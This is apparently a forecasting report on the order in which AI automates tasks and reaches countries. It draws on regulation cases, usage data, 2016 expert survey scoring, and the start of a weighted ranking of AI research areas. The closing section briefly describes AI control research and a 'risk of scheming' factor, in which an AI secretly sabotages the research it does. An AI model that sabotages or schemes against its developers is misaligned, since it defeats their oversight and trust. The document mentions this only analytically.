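Most of these rules stop AI from acting alone but don't stop a licensed person from using it. A lawyer, for example, can draft a contract with AI and then sign off on it. The rules should therefore delay automation more than adoption, so how much a forecaster should adjust for them depends on which of the two is being forecast.

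### Driverless taxis, city by city

Driverless taxis are a useful case because one company, Waymo, has taken much the same technology to cities with very different rules.

| City | State rules when Waymo arrived | Waymo opens driverless rides to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | permissive | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | permits from two agencies | June 2024 |
| Los Angeles | permits from two agencies | November 2024 |
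| Austin | permissive | March 2025 |
| Atlanta | permissive | June 2025 |
| New York | a driver must be at the wheel | not by the end of 2025 |

A forecaster in 2018 could have read the state laws and put the three cities in permissive states first, then the two in California, then New York. With ties counting half, that order has a concordance of 0.60, but five of its seven correctly ordered pairs involve New York. Without New York, the concordance is 0.40, which is worse than chance, because Waymo opened in both Californian cities before Austin and Atlanta, even though Texas and Georgia had passed permissive laws in 2017.

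Six cities are a tiny sample, but the result makes sense. New York's rule changed the order by keeping one of the country's largest taxi markets at the end of the list. California's permits slowed Waymo without putting the state behind more permissive ones, presumably because the markets are large and Waymo's engineers are nearby. Even the success with Phoenix may have little to do with law, since the city also has dry weather and wide streets.

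Forecasters could have predicted that California would take longer than Arizona, but not how much longer. In October 2023 a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and within weeks California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits, so the accident affected which company succeeded more than it affected which city came first.

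### Medicine, law and accounting

Rules can also change the order in which tasks are automated within one profession. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized a system called IDx-DR to screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. CheXNet had beaten radiologists at detecting pneumonia only a few months earlier, so a forecaster ranking the two tasks by feasibility might have ranked them equally. But IDx-DR screens for one disease and refers patients with a positive result to a specialist, whereas a chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions. In 2022 a system called ChestLink won European certification to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only for scans that look healthy.

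The automation of prescribing has started in the same way. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. In 2024 Utah had set up an office that can relax rules for AI experiments. A forecaster who knew about the office could reasonably have put Utah ahead of most other states, and renewals ahead of new prescriptions, but would have had to guess the year.

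Regulators seem to let AI act alone first where a mistake is unlikely to do much harm and a person can still catch it. A forecaster could have written down this rule before 2018, but three examples chosen afterward don't test it.

An AI legal service can be legal in one country and risky in another. American states forbid practicing law without a license. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI coach a defendant through an earpiece in traffic court, and its founder said that state bar officials had threatened prosecution. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. Named solicitors remain responsible for its work. Regulation explains only part of why legal work is behind in automation, since AI also had its lowest success rate on legal tasks in tests by Mertens and colleagues.

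Accounting has a clear legal boundary too. Anyone can sell bookkeeping software, but only a licensed accountant can sign an audit report. A forecaster should put bookkeeping first even without the law, because auditing requires more judgment. If bookkeeping is automated first, we therefore can't tell whether the law or the difficulty of auditing set the order. Court reporters and data entry clerks are a better comparison, because the law protects only the court reporters.

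### Professionals who could delegate and don't

Some professions may hold AI back even when no law requires it. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, looked for signs of this in "skills", files of instructions that let an AI agent repeat a task. Writing a skill takes effort, so it is better evidence than a chatbot question that someone means to hand over the task.

The researchers started from 3.8 million skill files on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and kept about 888,000 after removing duplicates, very short descriptions, files in other languages and skills unrelated to work. A language model turned the description of each skill, and each of about 18,000 O\*NET tasks, into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A task's score is its average similarity to all the skills:

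score of task t = (1 ÷ number of skills) × Σ similarity(t, s)

where the sum runs over every skill s. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by their importance. Computer programmers came first among 748 occupations, with 0.191, and oral surgeons last, with 0.041.

Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree, those that pay twice as much score about 0.025 higher when the 2023 exposure rating is held constant. That difference is close to the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of all occupations. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, those that pay twice as much score about 0.013 lower. Lee and colleagues conclude that the occupations best placed to automate their work are not the ones doing so.

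They offer two explanations for the shortfall. Work at the top may depend on judgment that people can't write down as instructions. Or professionals may be able to write it down but choose not to, because they have the independence and the incentive to control how fast others can copy their work. The data can't distinguish between the two. If the shortfall shrinks as agents improve, professionals probably lacked the tools, but if it persists, they are more likely to be withholding what they know.

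The low scores may also reflect how much of the work is done by hand and who publishes agents. The 20 lowest-scoring occupations include oral surgeons, podiatrists, prosthodontists, dermatologists and dentists. These are among the best-paid jobs that require a graduate degree, and much of the work is manual. Holding the 2023 rating constant should remove some of the effect of manual work, but perhaps not all. Doctors who build an agent to write patient letters also have little reason to publish it on GitHub, a website for programmers. The researchers found the same pattern in a separate marketplace with about 53,000 skills, so it is less likely to be specific to GitHub, but people chose to publish those skills too.

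The scores have a rank correlation of 0.26 with observed exposure in Claude's records, so by the usual conversion the two put about 59% of pairs of occupations in the same order. The scores also match Frey and Osborne's ranking no better than chance. Frey and Osborne's high-risk group and the top half of the new ranking overlap by 0.33 (the occupations in both groups divided by the occupations in either), and two unrelated halves of a list would overlap by a third. A forecaster could use this study to move well-paid licensed professions slightly later in the order, but it is too weak to justify moving them far.

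### Ranking countries by exposure

Countries differ in their laws, but they also differ in what people do for a living. *The Jagged Global Economy*, published in July 2026, uses the mix of occupations to give 141 countries an exposure score. The score is

n = Σ c × e ÷ Σ c

where the sum runs over 40 groups of occupations, c is the number of people in the country who work in a group, and e is the group's exposure. The values of e come from the International Labour Organization, which had 1,640 Polish workers rate how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts adjusted the ratings, and a model extended them to the remaining tasks.

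Suppose there are only three groups, with invented exposures of 0.45 for office work, 0.25 for services and 0.15 for farming. A country with 60% of its workers in offices, 35% in services and 5% on farms scores 0.365. A country with 15%, 35% and 50% in those groups scores 0.23. The real scores run from 0.14 in Burundi, where 3% of workers have white-collar jobs, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has a very large financial sector.

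*The Jagged Global Economy* then compares the scores with three measures of actual use: Claude use per person of working age, OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use per head, and Microsoft's estimate of the share of people who use AI. Exposure explained 77%, 81% and 61% of the variation in these measures, respectively. By the usual conversion, ranking countries by exposure would put about 84%, 86% and 79% of pairs in the right order. That is better than exposure scores do for occupations, and much better than the roughly two-thirds a forecaster would get by copying the order of countries from one past technology to another.

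But the method needs to beat simpler ones. This table shows the share of the variation in use that each set of predictors explains.

| Predictors | Claude (114 countries) | ChatGPT (88 countries) | Microsoft's estimate (106 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Income per head | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| White-collar share of jobs | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Income and white-collar share | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
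| All three | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Exposure scores add essentially nothing to what income and the white-collar share already predict. Income alone predicts Claude and ChatGPT use better than exposure does, and the white-collar share predicts all three measures better. Together, income and the white-collar share explain 93% of the variation in the exposure scores, so the scores contain little information of their own. Using different occupational ratings wouldn't help, because two alternatives the researchers tried, including the 2023 ratings, gave nearly the same ranking of countries, with rank correlations of 0.99. A forecaster can therefore use income and the white-collar share, without the exposure scores, to predict which countries will use AI most.

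The scores may be more useful for questions that national income can't answer. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with suitable data, mainly because more of them have office and sales jobs. The researchers also trace exposure through remittances, the money that migrants send home. Tajikistan's score is low, at 0.222, but remittances equal almost half of its GDP and come mostly from Russia, which scores 0.298. Counting remittances raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300. If AI reduced the demand for labor in Russia, families in Tajikistan could lose income before many people there used AI at work. But migrants may well do the least exposed jobs in Russia, and nobody has tested whether the adjusted order of countries predicts anything.

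### The current rankings

These methods order the rich countries badly, although the fit across all countries doesn't show it. Japan, France, Norway and the United States have almost identical exposure scores, between 0.316 and 0.323. Microsoft estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, 22.5% of working-age people used AI in Japan, 31.3% in the United States, 47.8% in France and 48.6% in Norway. A forecaster can be very confident that Norway is ahead of Burundi, but exposure scores don't help rank Norway against Japan.

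Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft infers this from records of its own software, adjusting for the devices people use, internet access and population. Its second-quarter estimates were 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% for Singapore and 18.8% for the world, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) lists the United States 21st, at 33.0%.

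The ranking of countries by AI use changes slowly from one quarter to the next. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that the US rose from 24th to 21st place in the first quarter, and it stayed there in the second. The biggest climb of the second quarter was only five places, by Saudi Arabia, from 30th to 25th. South Korea had the largest increase in use, from 37.1% to 40.6%, which put it 12th. Last quarter's ranking is therefore a very hard baseline to beat when forecasting a few months ahead.

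Countries rank differently by Claude use. Appel and colleagues divide each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country that uses Claude in proportion to that population scores 1. In August 2025 Israel led with 7, followed by Singapore (4.57), Australia (4.10), New Zealand (4.05) and South Korea (3.73). The US scored 3.62, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia had taken first place by July 2026, with a score of more than 6.

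France scores 1.94 on the Claude index, barely half the US figure, but ranks well ahead of the US on Microsoft's list. Microsoft counts people who use any of the major products, however little, while the Claude index counts conversations with one product. Claude also became available in the European Union about ten months later than in the US. A forecast of which country will adopt AI first therefore has to name its measure, just as a forecast about bookkeeping does.

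Income explains the broad pattern. In the Claude data, a country with 1% more GDP per person of working age has about 0.7% more use, so a country twice as rich has about 1.6 times as much. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that GDP per person still explained uneven use well. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes that claim, but the figure of 0.84 in the table supports it for the world as a whole.

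The gap in AI use between the leading countries and the rest is also growing. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the top 20 countries' share of use per head had risen from 45% to 48%. In Microsoft's figures for the second quarter, use was 28.8% in the global North and 16.2% in the global South, a wider gap than before. At least for now, this makes it safer to forecast the order in which rich and poor countries will automate work.

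Within the US, where much of the law is the same everywhere, income explains less than half of the variation in Claude use between states. The District of Columbia and Utah led in August 2025, with shares of US Claude use that were 3.82 and 3.78 times their shares of the national population, compared with 2.13 times for California. Use has become more even across states but less even across countries. The share of US use from the ten states that use Claude most fell from 40% to 38%.

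Place seems to affect the order of countries more than the order of tasks. Programming accounts for more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. As use per head rises, education, science and office work tend to take a larger share. There are local exceptions, such as Brazil, where courts adopted AI early and people ask Claude for legal help unusually often. People in countries with little use also hand over whole tasks more often, even after allowing for the different mix of tasks. But use per head is about 26 times as high in Israel as in India, so this tendency is very unlikely to put India ahead of Israel on automation.

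### What the outliers suggest about policy

Singapore's economy partly explains its high position. Nearly three-quarters of its workers have white-collar jobs, and its exposure score of 0.368 is among the highest. In Microsoft's data, an extra 0.10 of exposure goes with about 20 percentage points more use, so Singapore would be expected to be about nine points ahead of the US, but in the first quarter it was 32 points ahead.

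The UAE is much further from the prediction. Its exposure score is 0.281, so it should have been about nine points behind the US, but it was 39 points ahead. Its lead over second-placed Singapore also grew, from 6.7 points in the first quarter to 9.0 in the second, according to *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026).

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) links the leading countries' position to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use of AI. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* reports that about 67% of people in the UAE trust AI, compared with 32% in the US, and credits years of public education programs, including a summer camp.

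These explanations are plausible, but they come from looking only at countries that already lead. A fair test would list every country that invested early and check how many now lead. Using AI could also make people trust it, rather than the other way round, and Microsoft has a commercial interest because it sells AI to governments and has invested heavily in the UAE. The measure counts any use of AI, so a high figure could partly reflect migrants using chatbots to translate, which would be little evidence of automation at work. The UAE is good evidence that a country can use far more AI than its mix of jobs would predict, but it is much less clear which policy caused this. A forecaster might move a country up a few places if its government is pushing AI hard, but should keep a wide margin for error.

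### Putting friction into a forecast

The simplest approach is to add a delay to the date when AI becomes feasible and cost-effective. This works best for approvals, because past cases show how long they take and governments sometimes publish a timetable. For example, Britain passed a law on automated vehicles in 2024, and in 2025 the government said it expected to bring the law fully into force in the second half of 2027.

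A delay of this kind brings the common pace back into the forecast. Take the earlier items A and B, with expected waits of six and eleven years, and suppose that A also faces a legal delay of three years. A then arrives after nine years and is still first. But if AI progresses twice as fast as expected, A takes 3 + 3 = 6 years and B takes 5.5, so B is first. In general, if the pace multiplies both technical waits by k, A stays ahead only when

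6k + 3 < 11k

which means that k must be above 0.6. If AI progresses more than about 1.7 times as fast as expected, the order reverses. Faster progress shrinks the technical gaps between tasks but doesn't automatically shorten a legal process, so the faster AI improves, the more of the order depends on law.

A rule that reserves work for people is closer to a veto. The forecaster can give a probability v that the rule survives until the forecast's end date. If AI is sure to reach B by then, and p is the probability that A would come first without the rule, then

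P(A before B) = (1 − v) × p

If p is 0.92 and the rule has a 30% chance of surviving, the probability falls to 0.64. A single veto often covers many tasks. If one law reserves diagnosis, prescribing and referral for doctors, the forecaster should draw once for whether the law survives and apply the result to all three. Drawing separately for each task would greatly understate the chance that all three stay closed to AI.

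Where rules differ between jurisdictions, it is better to forecast each one separately and then define the national event. Suppose each of the 50 US states has a 5% chance of letting AI prescribe a certain drug by 2030, and the states decide independently. The chance that at least one allows it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, though a patient in any given state will probably still need a doctor. States copy one another, so the true chance of at least one is lower. Still, forecasters can often ignore strict rules in most places when predicting the first use anywhere, but not when predicting use by half of all patients.

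## Asking experts for the order, and testing the order they gave in 2016

A forecaster can also ask the people who build AI which work it will automate first. The research group AI Impacts did this in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2016 answers are the most useful because we can compare the order they gave with what happened over the next ten years.

### The surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, answered the first survey in May and June 2016. All had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. The 2022 survey drew 738 responses, a rate of 17%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered researchers who had published in any of six conferences and journals, and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%.

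The surveyed experts know AI, but most are not forecasters. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

The 2016 survey asked each researcher about four milestones chosen at random from a list of 32 narrow ones, so each milestone got between 24 and 52 answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the milestones, many of which are demanding. One requires a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, and another requires a robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets. In mathematics, AI has to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. A harder milestone requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top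 journals would publish, and to come up with the theorems as well.

A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could reach it within a year, whether or not it chose to. This definition makes forecasts easier to give but harder to score. For example, if no lab tries to build an AI that plays Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers of blocks, at champion level, we may never learn when that became feasible.

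About half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others estimated its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows the median answers for some milestones.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 4 | 90% |
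| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 5 | 70% |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 55% |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 7 | 25% |
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 10 | 50% |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | 57.5% |
| Win a 5 km race | 10 | 30% |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 30 | 1% |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | 5% |
| Prove publishable theorems | 50 | 5% |

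### Wording moves the dates, and also the order

Wording strongly affects the dates experts give. In the 2023 survey, the forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation, the 69-year gap described earlier. A machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so this order is close to impossible. The 2016 survey had the same problem.

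Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Question order may matter, since the question about all occupations came after questions about four specific jobs and one asking for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps thinking about surgeons makes full automation seem further away. The answers also depend on whether researchers are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, those who gave years expected machines to do every task in 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34.

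If a change of wording only doubled every date, the order would stay the same. We can test whether it does by ranking the 32 milestones from 2016 twice, once by the median number of years and once by the median chance within ten years. The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.55, which by the usual rough conversion means they put about 69% of pairs in the same order. For example, the essay milestone comes ahead of the LEGO milestone in one ranking and well behind it in the other.

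Some of this disagreement is sampling noise, because each milestone received only 24 to 52 answers, split between two wordings. People also like round numbers. Among researchers who answered in years, the median was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones. Researchers who gave probabilities distinguished among those 15, putting the chance of each within ten years at anywhere from 20% to 65%. A forecaster who wants an order should therefore probably ask for probabilities, or ask directly which item will come first.

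The order was more stable where the gaps were larger. Both wordings put truck drivers first among the survey's four occupations, then retail salespeople, then surgeons, then AI researchers.

### Levermore's scoring

Levermore (2023), then at the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts of the researchers who had given years. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been publicly reached by February 2023. The definition of "feasible" allows a lab a year of work, so he compared these outcomes with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, not 6.5.

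The researchers had given only three points for each milestone, so he rounded down to the nearest one. For Python code, they gave a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, so he counted their forecast as 10% after 5.5 years. He then calculated a Brier score and recalculated it with altered forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| As given | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
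| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| Every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Forecasts shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

Multiplying every date by the same number changes the pace of the forecast but keeps the milestones in order. Shuffling randomly reassigns the same dates among the milestones. The shuffled forecast did worse than any of the forecasts with a changed pace, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which milestones would come first.

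However, Levermore tried only one shuffle, and it scored worse than most. His rounding leaves so few different probabilities that we can work out how all possible shuffles would score. The average is about 0.27, and a little under a fifth score 0.31 or worse. Between 5% and 11% of shuffles do at least as well as the researchers, depending on how we round forecasts below 10%. So this is some evidence that the researchers could predict the order, but much weaker evidence than the gap between 0.21 and 0.31 suggests.

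A forecast with no order would also have scored nearly as well. Levermore estimated that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then. Giving every milestone the same 9-in-32 chance would have scored 0.22.

Rounding partly explains this. Six of the milestones that happened count as 10% forecasts, and those six account for more than two-thirds of the total error. Levermore notes that the rounding in his method is unfair to the researchers. He also calls his rulings somewhat subjective, and his 90% interval for the number of milestones reached runs from 7 to 15.

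### Counting pairs

Concordance tests the order more directly. It is the share of pairs in the right order, with ties counting half. Pairing each of the 10 milestones reached with each of the 22 not reached gives 220 pairs. The median years put 105 pairs in the right order and 57 in the wrong order, and 58 are tied. The concordance is therefore (105 + 29) ÷ 220, or 0.61. About 15% of random orders would score at least as high.

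Nearly all the wrong pairs and ties come from six milestones that had a median of ten years but had happened by 2023:

- making a video of a scene from a new angle
- transcribing speech
- writing simple Python code
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions with no definite answer
- explaining a computer's moves in a game.

Each of them came after nine unreached milestones in the forecast and tied with nine more. That makes 54 wrong pairs and 54 ties.

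This result looks weaker than the Brier comparison partly because the shuffle that Levermore used as a benchmark was so bad. Rounding also hid many of the mistakes in the Brier comparison. For instance, the researchers expected good translation after seven years and Python code after ten, but Python code came first by Levermore's rulings. Concordance counts that pair as wrong, but the Brier score treats both as 10% forecasts, so it doesn't reflect their order. Rounding hides the error in 30 of the 57 wrong pairs.

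The researchers who gave probabilities did better. Ranking the milestones by the chance they gave each of happening within ten years puts 146 pairs in the right order and 51 in the wrong order, with 23 ties, for a concordance of 0.72. Only about one random order in 40 would do as well. The published medians, which combine both groups, score about 0.67. With so few milestones, the difference between 0.72 and the other group's 0.61 could easily be luck, but judging the researchers only by the worse figure would be unfair.

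The result also depends on a few judgments about which tasks AI could do. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI could not yet translate as well as an untrained bilingual person or write a good high-school essay, and both judgments are debatable. If AI could already do both, the order from median years scores 0.65 instead of 0.61.

Three of the milestones (laundry, LEGO and the race) need a robot body. A forecaster who put those three last and ranked the rest as tied would have scored 0.57, so the researchers' detailed order improved on this simple rule, but not by much.

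### Two milestones in mathematics

In 2016 the researchers expected the Putnam and publishable theorems to be the last two milestones AI would reach, or close to it. AI has now reached the Putnam milestone and arguably the theorem milestone.

The evidence on the Putnam comes mostly from a similar contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad for high-school students. Chen reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) that a Chinese company's model earned a perfect score in July 2026, a year after the best models earned 35 points out of 42. Two Chinese companies reported perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*. Bradford (2026) argues in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* that AI would almost certainly take the highest honors at the Olympiad "and at similar contests". The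 Putnam is harder than the Olympiad in some respects, but by the fall AI was solving problems that, unlike the Putnam's, had no known solutions.

The main evidence on theorems is a set of new results that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that the company gave its model. By OpenAI's count, 63% are full solutions and 27% settle special cases. A computer has checked complete proofs for 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They judge at least three results to be of the kind that wins a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

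The work was also routine and mostly autonomous. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts average compute use at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November solved a far more famous problem but is weaker evidence on this point, because Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the search (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

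The milestone is still partly in doubt because it requires AI to come up with the theorems, and OpenAI gave its model problems that people had already posed. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) lists finding ideas for theorems as one step of doing mathematics, and says that AI is good at some steps but still pretty bad at others.

The papers may also be unpublishable as written. The mathematician Melissa Lee, quoted in theHigherGeometer (2026), says a senior colleague found one so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The Riemann proof has a similar problem, since it consists of 17 million lines of code with no conventional paper, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

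It seems fair to count the theorem milestone as reached, since researchers in 2016 surely thought of the proving as the hard part. But a strict judge could refuse to count it, so the scores below include that case.

Mathematics came much earlier than its place in the experts' order. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes a test in June 2026 in which the best model solved only six or seven of ten research-level problems. By December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months.

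By 2023, with seven more years of evidence, the researchers had corrected only part of the mistake. They gave AI at least an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years. But they still expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. They also expected it to wire a house before it reached either of those mathematical goals.

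### The order in December 2026

Adding the two mathematical milestones creates 41 new pairs. Both milestones arrived before the 20 that Levermore had ruled unreached, if those rulings still hold. The researchers' median forecasts put both after all 20, which range from Angry Birds at four years to the bestseller at 30, so 40 of the new pairs are wrong. In the remaining pair, the researchers correctly put the Putnam before theorems. The new totals are 106 right, 97 wrong and 58 tied, and the concordance falls from 0.61 to 0.52, barely better than chance. If the theorem milestone doesn't count as reached, the concordance is 0.56.

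A forecaster who ignores when each milestone arrived, and only compares the 12 reached with the 20 others, gets 0.48.

The main weakness of this update is that the other 20 rulings are nearly four years old. Some are very likely out of date, because language models have improved so much, and robots have improved too. The table compares the scores with and without the assumption that AI reached all the remaining milestones in language, speech and music, and the one in image recognition, after February 2023 but before the Putnam. This assumption is generous, since it includes the bestseller.

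| Order | February 2023 | December 2026, only mathematics added | December 2026, language, sound and images added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median years | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Chance within ten years | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Rule: robots last, all else tied | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The assumption hardly matters. The order from median years still does no better than 0.52, because the extra milestones add mistakes as well as successes. For instance, the median forecast was 5.5 years for folding laundry and 30 for writing a bestseller, but under the assumption AI would have written a bestseller first. The order from probabilities holds up better, but no longer clearly beats the rule that puts robots last.

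Robots are the largest remaining uncertainty. If they could also fold laundry, assemble any LEGO set and win the race before AI mastered the Putnam, the order from median years would score 0.54 and the simple rule would lose its advantage. If all 20 milestones came before the Putnam, the median years would score 0.67, ignoring the order of the 20 among themselves. That seems unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on the rulings, which somebody should redo.

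### What the errors have in common

Levermore noticed in 2023 that AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Progress in mathematics has since been faster than forecast too. The researchers who made the forecasts had expected AI to acquire dexterity before abstract reasoning, the opposite of the order Moravec's paradox suggests.

They also seem to have expected progress to continue in the areas where AI was already succeeding. AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol two months before the survey opened, and AI that learned to play Atari games was among the best-known results in the field. The median forecasts for Angry Birds, StarCraft and a test on Atari games were all five years or less. Much of the field then moved on to language models, and a single method made progress on answering questions, code and mathematics.

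The forecasts for games may have been better than their scores suggest. The survey was about what was feasible, but we can only observe what labs chose to do. The fact that nobody has reached a milestone is weak evidence that a top lab couldn't reach it in a year, especially for a game that no top lab cares about. Without the six unreached game milestones, the order from median years would have scored 0.68 in 2023, and 0.58 after adding mathematics.

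If related milestones arrive early or late together, the shared error cancels in comparisons between two language tasks, but not between a language task and a robot task. A single surprise about language models can therefore put dozens of pairs in the wrong order, which is roughly what happened here.

That suggests the researchers should have done better within families than between them, but there is little sign that they did. Among the milestones in language, speech, music and code, the median years had a concordance of only 0.54 in February 2023. So many of those medians were exactly ten years that there was hardly any order to test.

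### Did the dates hold up better?

Taken together, the researchers' dates were about right. Levermore counted 10 milestones reached where the researchers had expected about nine, and moving all the dates earlier or later made the forecast worse. The ten-year forecasts also look reasonable in total. Adding up the chances gives about 13 milestones by mid-2026 from the researchers who gave probabilities, and about 18 from those who gave years. AI has reached at least 12, and perhaps many more.

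The dates for individual milestones were much less reliable. The Putnam took about ten years instead of the forecast 35, and theorems took about ten instead of 50. The researchers who gave probabilities gave each a 5% chance of happening within ten years. Both happened within about ten, if one allows for the year of work included in the definition of "feasible".

On this list, the forecasters got the common pace about right but made large errors on individual items. The statistical case for forecasting order depends on nearly the opposite, that most of the error comes from the common pace. The gaps between the medians were also small, and nearly half of the medians were exactly ten years.

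But one survey tests the common pace only once, so the experts could have got it right by luck. The later surveys suggest that researchers are not confident about it. Between 2022 and 2023, their date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. The dates for the 32 narrow milestones moved only one year earlier on average, with a standard deviation of two years, so the changes specific to each milestone were larger than the change they had in common. So the 2016 survey gives little reason to trust the experts' order more than their dates, at least for narrow milestones less than a decade away.

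## Combining the evidence into one forecast: a worked example

Technical difficulty, cost, law and expert opinion often suggest different orders, and a forecaster has to combine them into one. The simplest method is to rate every item on several factors, decide how much each factor matters, and take a weighted average. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (Wehner, January 2026) applies this method to AI research and includes enough numbers for anyone to redo the calculation.

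Wehner forecasts the order in which ten areas of AI research will speed up tenfold because of AI, meaning that each makes ten years of progress in one. This doesn't require full automation, because AI could take over only the slowest tasks or improve the quality of the research. Wehner deliberately gives no dates. Other forecasters had already dated a general speed-up, but they treated AI research as a single item. In one survey, for example, experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would accelerate threefold by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

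Five of the areas aim to make AI safer and five to make it more capable.

| Area | Aim | What researchers work on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | capabilities | software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps | 7.35 |
| Training efficiency | capabilities | training and running models with less computing | 7.09 |
| Data generation | capabilities | producing and selecting training data | 6.22 |
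| Post-training | capabilities | training a model further after its main training run | 6.21 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | safety | testing whether a model could help to cause serious harm | 5.93 |
| AI control | safety | staying safe even if a model works against its developers | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | safety | finding out what happens inside a model | 5.53 |
| Pre-training improvements | capabilities | better algorithms for the main training run | 5.37 |
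| Scalable oversight | safety | supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | safety | the concepts behind making AI pursue the intended goals | 4.04 |

Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Wehner concludes that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does.

### The calculation

Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher rating means that AI should speed up the area sooner:

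- task length (short tasks rate higher)
- how far the work relies on engineering rather than new insights
- how much data exists to train AI on
- feedback quality, meaning how clearly researchers can tell whether they have made progress
- how far progress depends on labor rather than computing power
- the risk of scheming, meaning that an AI might secretly sabotage the research
- how much AI companies want to automate the area.

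Each rating is five-eighths Wehner's judgment, based on reading papers and AI-written research reports, and three-eighths the judgment of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Wehner alone chose the weights. The exercise took about a week, and Wehner asks readers to take the conclusions lightly.

The next table recalculates the highest and lowest scores.

| Factor | Weight | Agent scaffolding: rating | Weight × rating | Alignment theory: rating | Weight × rating |
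|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 1.0 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Engineering, not insight | 1.5 | 7.50 | 11.25 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Data | 0.2 | 5.88 | 1.176 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 7.50 | 18.75 | 1.38 | 3.45 |
| Labor, not computing | 2.5 | 6.62 | 16.55 | 10.00 | 25.00 |
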